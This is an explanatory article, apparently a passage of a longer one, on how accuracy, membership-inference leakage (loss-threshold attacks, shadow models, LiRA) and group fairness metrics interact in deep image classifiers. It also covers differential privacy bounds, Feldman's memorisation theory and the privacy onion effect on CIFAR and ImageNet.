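# Accuracy, membership-inference privacy and group fairness in deep image classifiers: how they trade off and how they are measured together

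## What is measured: accuracy, membership leakage and group differences

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry", or "smiling" or "not smiling". Most classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass the pixels through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled pictures sets the millions of adjustable numbers in those layers, called weights. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly. When the pictures show people, two further properties matter. Membership privacy is how hard it is to tell, from the classifier's behaviour, whether a particular picture was in its training set. Group fairness is how evenly the classifier treats groups of people, such as women and men, or people with lighter and darker skin.

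A change in training that improves accuracy, privacy or fairness often affects the other two. For example, adding noise during training to protect privacy lowers accuracy, and may lower it more for one group than for another. Whether the result counts as an improvement also depends on the metric, because researchers measure leakage and fairness in several ways, and two of these metrics can rank the same two models in opposite order.

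### Confidence, loss and the two accuracies

Given an image x, a classifier f returns a number between 0 and 1 for each class, and these numbers add up to 1. To produce them, the last layer computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The number for class y, written f(x)_y, is the classifier's confidence in y, and the prediction is the class with the highest confidence. The prediction can be wrong even when its confidence is as high as 0.99.

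Training lowers a loss, a penalty on each picture that grows as the classifier's confidence in the true label shrinks. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log f(x)_y, which is about 0.01 when that confidence is 0.99 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss in many small steps. Each step takes a random batch of training pictures, computes the gradient of their average loss (the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest), and shifts the weights in the opposite direction.

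Pictures in the training set are members, and all others are non-members. Training accuracy is the accuracy on members. Test accuracy, which matters to users, is the accuracy on non-members from the same source. Carlini, Chien and colleagues point out in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that any large enough network eventually reaches 100% training accuracy; high test accuracy is harder to achieve. Their running example is a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. It correctly labelled 92% of another 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, eight points below its training accuracy. Such a gap can help an outsider identify members, because it means the network behaves differently on them.

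### The membership inference game

If every scan in a training set came from a cancer patient, anyone who can show that a person's scan was in the set learns that person's diagnosis. A face photograph from a study of people with HIV carries the same risk. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) names both diseases as cases where membership alone would reveal someone's health status.

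Researchers define the threat precisely as a game between a challenger and an attacker. In Carlini and colleagues' version, the challenger draws a training set from a population of labelled pictures and trains a classifier on it. The challenger then flips a coin and picks a picture from the training set if it lands heads, or draws a fresh one from the same population if it lands tails. The attacker receives the picture with its true label, may query the classifier and draw more pictures from the population, and must guess whether the picture is a member of the training set. A membership inference attack is any method for making that guess.

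The attacker already has the picture, so the game does not cover reconstructing an unknown face. Members and non-members must come from the same population, since otherwise the attacker can win even if the model leaks nothing. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case in which every training picture starts with a pixel of value 0 and every test picture with a pixel of value 1, so that even a well-protected model would fail the test.

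The attacker's guess is a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the example is a non-member. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker mistakes for members.

### From a loss threshold to LiRA

The simplest attack, due to Yeom and colleagues, uses only the loss. Training lowers the loss on members, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever the loss falls below a chosen threshold. Against the CIFAR-10 network above, with half the pictures members, the attack was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But while the guess "non-member" was right for all of the 1% of pictures with the highest loss, "member" was right for only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss. This is because some pictures, such as a plain photograph of a ship,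 get a low loss whether or not the network trained on them.

Shadow models let an attacker observe how a classifier's outputs differ for members instead of assuming it. In the method of Shokri and colleagues, the attacker gathers pictures similar to the target's training data and trains several classifiers of the same type, the shadow models, on random subsets of them. The attacker knows which pictures each shadow model was trained on, and so can label its outputs as coming from members or non-members. The attacker then trains another network to distinguish the two groups from the outputs and the class label, and applies it to the target's outputs. The method gains little over a simple loss threshold at the low false-positive rates that matter. When Carlini and colleagues allowed one false positive per thousand non-members, it found 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 members, while the loss threshold found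 essentially none.

Neither attack accounts for how hard each picture is to classify. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) explains that early attacks applied one global threshold to every sample, and that calibrating the threshold to each sample makes the attack much stronger.

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), introduced by Carlini and colleagues, does this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The lemma states that, among all tests with a given false positive rate, the one that finds the most true positives compares the likelihood of the observation under the alternative hypothesis with its likelihood under the null. Ideally the observation would be the entire trained network, but nobody can compute the probability of a particular set of weights. LiRA therefore reduces the network to one number, its confidence in the picture's true label. For a picture x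 with label y, the attacker proceeds as follows.

1. Train N shadow models on random subsets of the available data, half of them with x and half without.
2. Query each shadow model on x and convert its confidence p into a logit, φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).
3. Fit a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in to the logits from the models with x, and another with mean μ_out and variance σ²_out to those from the models without x.
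4. Query the target model on x, compute its logit φ, and take the ratio of the two densities at that point: Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out).
5. Guess "member" if Λ exceeds a threshold.

The logit scale makes both distributions roughly Gaussian, whereas raw confidences cluster near 0 and 1 and losses are not Gaussian either. Four numbers per picture, a mean and a variance for each distribution, are then enough. This let Carlini and colleagues use 400 times fewer shadow models to match an earlier attack that did not assume Gaussian distributions. Some papers, including *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026), report the logarithm of Λ, so that zero means no evidence either way.

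Two hypothetical images illustrate this. One is unusual, such as a ship photographed from directly above, and shadow models give it a mean logit of 1 when trained without it and 4 when trained with it. The other is ordinary, and the corresponding means are 6 and 6.5. All standard deviations are 1. The target model returns a logit of 4 on the unusual image and 6.5 on the ordinary one, which correspond to confidences of 98.2% and 99.85%. An attack based on loss would rate the ordinary image as the more likely member. LiRA would choose the unusual image, because its likelihood ratio is e^4.5, or about 90, compared with e^0.125, or about 1.13, for the ordinary one. LiRA's ranking is the better one, since any model would give the ordinary image a confidence close to 99.85%, whether or not it was trained on that image.

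Step 1 takes the most computation. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 at about six minutes each, or roughly a day in total. The same shadow models can be used for every picture in the dataset if each picture is in half of the subsets. An attacker who learns of a target picture only later would have to train new models, so Carlini and colleagues also offer an offline version of the attack. It uses only models trained in advance without the target picture, and estimates how improbable such a high confidence would be for a non-member. At an FPR of 0.1%, the offline version's TPR was at most 20% lower than that of the full attack with the same number of shadow models.

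Newer attacks are designed to use even less computation. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* presents RMIA, which also compares the target picture with other pictures from the population. It works with as few as one extra model and, in the paper's tests, had more power than earlier attacks at every false positive rate. However, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still describes LiRA as widely regarded as the state of the art at extremely low false positive rates for attackers who see only a model's outputs.

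Results also depend on who runs the attack. An auditor who owns the training set can tune the attack with the true membership labels, while an outsider has to tune it on shadow models, whose settings may not carry over. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls these audit mode and attack mode, and classes LiRA as native to audit mode. Published LiRA figures are therefore nearer to a worst case than to what an outsider could achieve.

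### Scoring an attack

Every attack above compares a score with a threshold, and a threshold that misses fewer members also wrongly flags more non-members. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds, and the area under it is the attack AUC. It equals the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *The Impact of Generalization Techniques* (Hassanpour, Zarei and colleagues, 2024) measures privacy by attack AUC and combines it with accuracy and bias in a single harmonic score.

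The alternative to AUC is to fix the false positive rate (FPR) at a very low value, usually 0.1%, and report the true positive rate (TPR), the share of members the attack finds at that setting. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% means the attack wrongly flags one non-member. An attack can do well on AUC and badly on TPR at low FPR, or the reverse.

- Attack A gives 100 of the members a higher score than anyone else. It cannot tell the other 900 members from the non-members. Its AUC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.
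- Attack B gives 100 of the non-members a lower score than anyone else. It cannot tell the other 900 non-members from the members. Its AUC is also 0.55.

An FPR of 0.1% allows one of 1,000 non-members to be wrongly labelled a member. At that threshold, attack A finds about 101 members, a TPR of 10.1%, and attack B finds about one, a TPR of 0.11%. Both attacks yield some information about 100 pictures, but only attack A can identify specific members. An attack that thresholds the loss resembles attack B.

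Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. In the table below, balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses when half the pictures are members. Like AUC, it averages over all the pictures. CIFAR-100 is a companion benchmark to CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
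|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom et al.) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models (Shokri et al.) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Outliers only (Long et al.) | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

Long and colleagues' attack gives confident predictions only for outliers, which are pictures unlike any others in the dataset. It has the lowest balanced accuracy in the table but the second-highest TPR at low FPR, after LiRA. An average over all pictures can therefore understate the leakage for a minority of them.

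A low false positive rate still does not settle whether an accusation deserves belief, because that depends on how rare members are. If a fraction p of the pictures an attacker tries are members, the share of accusations that are correct (the precision) is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

On CIFAR-10, LiRA reaches a TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1%. Its precision is then 99% if half the candidates are members, 90% if a tenth are, and 46% if one in a hundred is. Jebreel and colleagues require 95% precision when a tenth of the candidates are members. LiRA falls short of this at an FPR of 0.1% but reaches 99.6% at an FPR of 0.001%, where it finds 2.2% of the members. Jebreel and colleagues also require, among other things, that the target generalise well and be accurate enough for someone to deploy, and that the attack take less computation than training the target did. After checking the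 best-known attacks against all their conditions, they conclude that membership inference is a weak threat in practice and that relying on it overstates risk. Carlini and colleagues instead count an attack as successful if it reliably exposes even a few people in a sensitive dataset. The two groups disagree about how worrying a given result is. This matters less when comparing two ways of training, because at a fixed FPR and a fixed share of members, a higher TPR always means higher precision.

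### Differences between groups

A group is a set of people or pictures that share an attribute such as gender or skin tone, whereas a class is a label that the classifier predicts. The simplest fairness measures are based on each group's accuracy. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between two groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group. Reporting both helps because a developer can close the gap by making the classifier less accurate on the better-served group, which does not raise worst-group accuracy.

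Accuracy counts false positives and false negatives together, but for a yes-or-no label such as "smiling" it is often useful to separate them. Hardt, Price and Srebro set out the standard fairness criteria in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). In the notation used here, Y is the true label, Ŷ is the predicted label and A is the group.

- Demographic parity requires the same share of positive predictions in each group: Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = 0] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = 1].
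- Equalized odds requires the same share of positive predictions among the true positives of each group, and likewise among the true negatives: Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y] for y = 0 and y = 1.
- Equal opportunity keeps only the half of equalized odds that concerns true positives.

Equalized odds requires a classifier to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. (These are the rates for the classifier's labels, not those of a membership-inference attack.) Real classifiers don't meet this requirement exactly, and papers measure the difference in different ways. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald et al., 2025) defines the equalized odds difference as the larger of the two gaps between groups. *FairBalance* (2021) describes a variant that averages them. If the true positive rates differ by 20 points and the false positive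 rates are equal, the first method gives 20 and the second gives 10, so it is worth checking which method each paper uses before comparing their figures.

Bias amplification takes the data as its baseline. It is the skew in a model's predictions minus the skew in the true labels, so a positive value means that the model exaggerated an imbalance and a negative one, in the reading of *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), that the model dampened it. For face attributes, Hassanpour and colleagues use the formula

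Bias = P_w / (P_w + P_m) − N_w / (N_w + N_m),

where P_w and P_m are the numbers of women and men whom the model labels as having the attribute, and N_w and N_m are the numbers who have it. They use a simpler measure where the two "groups" are colour and greyscale pictures in equal numbers: for each class they take the share of predictions that falls on the more favoured kind, subtract 0.5, and average over classes. It runs from 0 for no bias to 0.5 for the maximum.

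The disagreements appear in a small example where a classifier labels 100 pictures of women and 100 of men as smiling or not, and more of the women are smiling.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60 | 40 |
| Smiling, and predicted smiling | 45 | 35 |
| Not smiling, but predicted smiling | 5 | 15 |
| All predicted smiling | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 87.5% |
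| False positive rate | 12.5% | 25% |

The accuracy gap is zero, worst-group accuracy is 80%, and demographic parity holds exactly. But the classifier misses a quarter of the smiling women and an eighth of the smiling men, and it wrongly labels non-smiling men as smiling at twice the rate of non-smiling women. The equalized odds difference is 12.5 points. Bias amplification is 50/100 − 60/100 = −0.10, because women make up 60% of the people who smile and 50% of those predicted to smile.

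A perfect classifier in place of this one would reduce the accuracy gap, the equalized odds difference and bias amplification to zero, but it would miss demographic parity by 20 points, since 60 women and 40 men would receive the label. This is one of Hardt and colleagues' two objections to demographic parity. The other is that a decision-maker can satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other in matching proportions. A third classifier, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups, satisfies equalized odds but still has an accuracy gap. It classifies 82% of the women and 78% of the men correctly, and the gap exists only because the groups contain different shares of smiling people.

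Reducing bias amplification lowers a model's bias only to the level already in the training data, as the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains. A model that faithfully reproduces a badly skewed dataset therefore shows no amplification. Zhao and colleagues proposed the first measure of bias amplification in 2017. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), by Wang and Russakovsky, found that this measure conflated different kinds of amplification and ignored how common each group is, and proposed a replacement. The paper also recommends confidence intervals, because a model's fairness varies from one training run to the next.

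Group measures can also diverge on real data. Demelius and colleagues compared ordinary and privacy-protecting training on several datasets and found that private training can worsen one group measure without worsening another. In their example, which uses census records (the Adult dataset) rather than images, private training widened the accuracy gap between women and men but not the gap in classifier AUC. All these measures also require people to be sorted into groups. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019), from which Hassanpour and colleagues took their bias formulas, leaves open what to do when an attribute such as gender isn't discrete, or when developers never noticed the imbalance that matters.

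### Differential privacy and the limit it sets on attacks

An attack measures leakage after training, and a stronger attack may come along later. Differential privacy (DP) limits the leakage in advance, for attacks known and unknown. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single picture. In the definition that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

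Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

One picture can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. Abadi and colleagues recommend a δ below one divided by the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, researchers commonly use 10⁻⁵.

Ordinary SGD offers no such guarantee, because nothing limits how much one unusual image can change the weights. Abadi and colleagues' DP-SGD changes each training step.

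1. Draw a random batch, including each of the N training pictures independently with probability L/N, so that L is the expected batch size.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each picture in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient g to length at most C by dividing it by max(1, ‖g‖/C). With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by L.
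5. Move the weights a small step against this noisy average.

During training, a procedure called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss from each step, and at the end it computes an (ε, δ) pair for the whole run.

Clipping has to come before averaging. Many developers clip the averaged gradient for stability, but that doesn't limit how much any one image contributes to the average. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) explains that once each image contributes at most C, noise proportional to C is enough to mask it. Nothing the developer does with the noisy gradient afterwards weakens the guarantee, a property that *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) calls immunity to post-processing. Step 2 is slow because standard software produces only the batch average, and computing a separate gradient for each image takes much longer.

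The accounting method can greatly change the published ε. Abadi and colleagues consider a run of 10,000 steps with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best general theorem available to them gave ε ≈ 9.34, while their own accountant, which uses the exact shape of the noise, gave ε ≈ 1.26. The training, the noise and the real leakage are the same in both cases, but the second proof gives a tighter bound. A lower ε in a newer paper may therefore reflect better accounting.

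The limit on membership inference follows from the definition in a few lines. Fix a picture x, let D be a training set that contains it, and let D′ be the same set without it. Let S be the set of all trained models on which the attacker, given x, would guess "member". Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the chance of guessing "member" when x is one, which is the TPR, and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the chance of the same guess when x is not, which is the FPR. Putting both into the definition gives

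TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Erlingsson and colleagues state this as a proposition, following an earlier result by Hall and colleagues. The derivation does not depend on how the attacker arrives at the guess, so the limit applies even to an attacker who has the weights and every other training picture. The inequality also holds when both rates are averaged over the same pictures.

At an FPR of 0.1% with δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 1, the upper limit on the TPR is 2.718 × 0.001 + 0.00001, so no attack can find more than about 0.27% of the members. At ε = 8 the limit is 2.98, which rules out nothing because a rate can never exceed 1. The same is true for any ε above about 6.9. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves that (ε, δ)-DP is equivalent to two conditions on the attacker's errors, the limit just derived and its mirror image, FPR + e^ε × (1 − TPR) ≥ 1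 − δ. At ε = 8 the second condition caps the TPR at 99.97%, which gives almost no protection.

DP-SGD at ε = 8 protects far better than that cap implies, because the cap has to hold for every procedure that satisfies the same (ε, δ) pair, including those that leak more than DP-SGD. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) propose reporting a different number, μ, in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*. If a procedure has a given μ, telling members from non-members is at least as hard as telling which of two normal distributions a single draw came from, when both have standard deviation 1 and their means are μ apart. The cap becomes TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. They find that this description fits DP-SGD almost exactly in practical settings, and their rule of thumb is to require σ of at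 least 2 and at least 400 steps. The last column here is calculated with their conversion from ε to μ.

| ε (at δ = 10⁻⁵) | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR, from (ε, δ) alone | μ | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR, from μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27 | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.50 | 0.48% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.92 | 1.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 1.67 | 7.8% |

The two calculations nearly agree at ε = 1 but differ greatly at ε = 8, a common setting in image experiments.

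The 7.8% cap is not comparable with the 8.4% that LiRA achieved on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, so their closeness does not show that ε = 8 gives almost no protection. LiRA's figure is an average over pictures whose exposure varies widely, whereas the cap holds for every picture, including the most exposed. The cap also allows for an attacker much better informed than LiRA's. Gomez and colleagues note that attacks come close to the computed limits when the auditor can choose the entire training set, often a pathological one, but tend to fall well short on ordinary data. Erlingsson and colleagues measured this gap in one case, though again on a table of records (shopping histories) rather than images. For a model with a proven ε of 10, a simple loss-based attack showed only that the true ε was at least 0.04. The actual leakage lay between the two values, and a stronger attack would have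 raised the lower one.

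## Rare images: why accuracy, leakage and group gaps are connected

The images that an attacker can reliably identify as part of the training set tend to be unusual for their class. Unusual images also matter for accuracy, because a classifier may have only one training example from which to learn about similar images. If one group of people supplies a disproportionate share of the unusual images, that group is more exposed to leakage and loses more accuracy when a developer suppresses the leakage.

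### Why accurate classifiers memorise

Neural networks usually fit even the wrong labels in their training sets. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that this is necessary for high accuracy on data with many rare subtypes, whereas classical learning theory treats it as a fault that good training should prevent.

A class such as "bird" is a mixture of subtypes that differ in species, viewing angle and background. A few subtypes are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. Many subtypes therefore appear exactly once in a training set. If the classifier can't infer the label of such a picture from the rest of the data, it either memorises the label or misclassifies the picture.

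Whether memorising the label of a lone training picture helps on new pictures depends on how common its subtype is. If the subtype makes up roughly one picture in n, where n is the number of training pictures, more will turn up after training, and the memorised label will be right for them. If the subtype is far rarer than that, memorising gains almost nothing. These cases can't be distinguished from a single example, so the best strategy is to memorise the label in both. Memorising is also best when the lone picture has a wrong label, as long as that label is still the most likely guess. In a common subtype, memorising a wrong label can reduce accuracy on new pictures, because many similar pictures have the correct label.

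Feldman defines memorisation for one example at a time. Let M be a training procedure, D a training set, and D∖i the same set without its i-th example, a picture x_i with label y_i. Then

mem(M, D, i) = Pr[M(D) labels x_i as y_i] − Pr[M(D∖i) labels x_i as y_i],

where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. A value near 1 means that the classifier gets the picture right only because it trained on it. A value near 0 means that the picture's presence makes no difference to the prediction. Averaged over all examples and over random draws of the training set, memorisation is almost exactly the gap between training and test accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network with 100% training accuracy and 92% test accuracy thus has an average memorisation of about 0.08.

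In its simplest form, Feldman's theorem puts a price on failing to memorise:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (number of lone examples the classifier gets wrong).

A lone example is the only one of its subtype in the training set, and τ is the expected frequency of a subtype given that it appeared exactly once. Feldman calculates τ for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subtypes and n = 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/n and about 17% of the examples are lone ones. A classifier that can only guess their labels among ten classes gets 90% wrong. This adds 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to the lowest possible error of about 15%.

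The theorem assumes that enough subtypes have frequencies near 1/n (otherwise τ is negligible) and that their labels are hard to predict from the other subtypes. If a class's rare members looked much like its common ones, neither condition would hold in practice, and a classifier could do well on that class while memorising little.

### What memorisation gives away

A crude attacker sees only the predicted label and guesses "member" whenever it is correct. For a given picture, this attacker's true positive rate is the first probability in Feldman's definition, and the false positive rate is the second. The difference between the two rates, called the attacker's advantage, therefore equals the picture's memorisation. A defence that leaves a picture's memorisation at 0.5 cannot hide the picture's membership from someone who can query the classifier.

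A picture with low memorisation in Feldman's sense can still be vulnerable to membership inference. In the earlier LiRA example, networks trained without the ship photographed from above gave it a mean logit of 1, with a standard deviation of 1. A positive logit means a confidence above 50%, and so a correct prediction. At least 84% of these networks therefore label the picture correctly, which limits its memorisation to 0.16. Yet LiRA's likelihood ratio for it was about 90, because LiRA also uses the rise in confidence that comes from training on the picture.

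Differential privacy (DP) directly limits memorisation. Suppose a classifier trained without a picture would have a one-in-ten chance of labelling it correctly. DP caps the chance after training on the picture at e^ε × 0.1 + δ, which is about 27% at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the cap exceeds 100%, so the guarantee alone no longer prevents memorisation. Feldman concludes that some of the accuracy lost under DP is inherent in long-tailed data and that better techniques will not recover it.

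### Testing the argument on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The definition is hard to apply directly because it requires retraining many times without each picture in turn, which means millions of training runs for 50,000 pictures. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. They trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. About 70% of the networks had therefore trained on any given picture. The picture's estimated memorisation is the share of these networks that classify it correctly minus the share of the other networks that do. Each network contributes to the estimate for every picture, as each shadow model does in LiRA.

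Memorisation was common. About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures had a memorisation estimate of at least 0.3, and 18,099 of CIFAR-100's 50,000 had one of at least 0.25. The pictures with the highest estimates were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% from ImageNet and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed the same number of pictures at random. The 0.8-point difference is modest, but it understates the contrast between memorised and ordinary pictures because about a third of the randomly chosen pictures would themselves have been memorised.

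Feldman and Zhang also tested whether memorising a picture helps a model classify others of the same subtype. They defined the influence of a training picture on a test picture as the difference in accuracy on the test picture between models trained with and without the training picture. They then looked for pairs from the same class in which the training picture had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence on the test picture of at least 0.15.

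| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test pictures in them | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test pictures with only one such training picture | 774 | 1,298 |

They then removed the training pictures in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 pictures or about 2% of the training set. Over 100 runs, average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test pictures in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, and this drop accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Removing the rare pictures barely lowered accuracy on test pictures that didn't resemble them, as Feldman's argument predicts.

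The loss of 2.54 points does not estimate the effect of removing all memorised pictures, because Feldman and Zhang chose the removed pictures for having helped on this test set. Some of the benefit also comes from how the benchmark was collected. Nearly all influences above 0.4 involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar subjects in unrelated photographs.

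Feldman and Zhang also tried training one network on all the data and retraining only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 memorised pictures in CIFAR-100, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. Most memorisation happens in the earlier layers, so an auditor who retrains only the last layer will miss it.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) accepts that learning from long-tailed data requires memorisation, but warns that memorisation can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong. It also cautions that some proofs that memorisation is necessary may not apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, arguing that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

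### The privacy onion effect

If a minority of pictures accounts for most of the privacy risk, a developer might delete them and retrain. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tried this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They trained 200,000 networks on random halves of the data, ran LiRA against them, and scored each picture by how often the attack guessed its membership correctly. They then deleted the 5,000 most exposed of the 50,000 pictures and repeated the procedure on the remaining 45,000. The new networks were at most two percentage points less accurate.

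On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 0.01%, LiRA originally found 1.5% of the members. It found only 0.1% of the 45,000 images that would be kept, so deleting the others should have cut the attack's success rate by a factor of 15. But after the deletion and retraining, LiRA found 0.6% of those same 45,000 images. Carlini and colleagues named this exposure of previously safe images after the layers of an onion.

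They tested four other explanations on CIFAR-10, and none of them held up.

- Noise in the scores: two separate sets of 100,000 networks agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed pictures.
- A smaller training set: deleting 5,000 random pictures, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack about as successful as before.
- Freed capacity, meaning that a network with fewer outliers to memorise has room for new ones: adding 5,000 CIFAR-100 pictures with random labels gave the network plenty to memorise, but did not protect the remaining CIFAR-10 pictures.
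- Duplicates: the effect persisted after the removal of 5,275 duplicate pictures.

A picture's exposure to membership inference depends on whether the training set contains similar pictures. Carlini and colleagues took ten pictures that had no duplicates and whose exposure had risen sharply. Deleting all 5,000 outliers had raised the attacker's average advantage on them from 0.42 to 0.80. Deleting only the 25 most influential pictures for each one produced more than half of that increase. For ten randomly chosen pictures, the same treatment raised the advantage only from 0.34 to 0.42.

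This fits Feldman's definition of memorisation, which depends on both the example and the training set it belongs to. A picture of an unusual frog is less unusual when the set contains two others like it. If those two are deleted, the network has to memorise the remaining one. A privacy audit is therefore valid only for the training set it examined. If some people withdraw their photographs, others who stay may become easier to identify, even though the audit had found them safe.

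Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, still suggest deleting exposed pictures as a remedy, and leave to future work whether deletion creates new risks. They examined which CIFAR-10 pictures stay exposed in a network that generalises well. The network reached 91.8% test accuracy, but an attack based on loss still achieved an AUC of 0.56. The pictures that the attack identified at a false positive rate of 1% lay mostly at the edges of their classes in a map of the network's internal features, and included a cat behind a red net and a tiny bird in a blue sky. This agrees with the earlier studies, but the evidence is mainly visual, and the comparison with LiRA showed that a single loss threshold is a poor way to find the most exposed pictures.

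### Which datasets leak more

The same reasoning helps explain why similar convolutional networks leak more on some datasets than on others. CIFAR-100 has as many training pictures as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, which leaves 500 pictures per class instead of 5,000. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified more than three times as large a share of members in CIFAR-100 as in CIFAR-10. Exposure is also less concentrated in CIFAR-100. Excluding the 5,000 most exposed pictures from the count reduced LiRA's success by a factor of about 5 there, compared with 15 on CIFAR-10.

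Variety within a class also matters. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs of the kind described above in CIFAR-100, but only 35 in MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. They attribute the difference to MNIST's low variety and large number of examples per class.

Duplicates lower the measured leakage. When a training set contains two copies of a photograph, a network trained without one of them has still learned from the other, so the attacker sees little difference. For the five CIFAR-10 pictures most affected, Carlini and colleagues found that removing one or two copies raised the attacker's advantage by 42 percentage points on average. But copying pictures on purpose is no defence, because the copies would enter the training set together with the original, and an attacker would find two copies easier to detect than one.

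Comparisons between datasets should also use the same network. On CIFAR-10 alone, Khalil and colleagues measured an attack AUC of 0.60 against a network with 770,000 weights and 0.64 against a differently designed network with 11 million.

### From rare images to groups

Feldman's theorem also predicts that limiting memorisation will reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. Feldman calculated the reduction for ten classes with Zipf-distributed subtypes and capped each example's memorisation at 0.5. In this setting, the cap has the same effect as differential privacy for the labels at ε ≈ 1.8.

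| Subtypes | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Error added by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Each row can stand for one group in a mixed training set. The group in the first row has ten examples per subtype on average. A group with a fifth as many examples, or with the same number of examples but five times as many subtypes, has two per subtype and loses more than twice as much accuracy. The calculation assumes that the groups share no subtypes, so the classifier learns nothing about one group from pictures of another.

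If small or varied groups need more memorisation, they should also leak more. Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, define a group's vulnerability as

V_z = 2 × Pr[the attack guesses correctly | the example belongs to group z] − 1,

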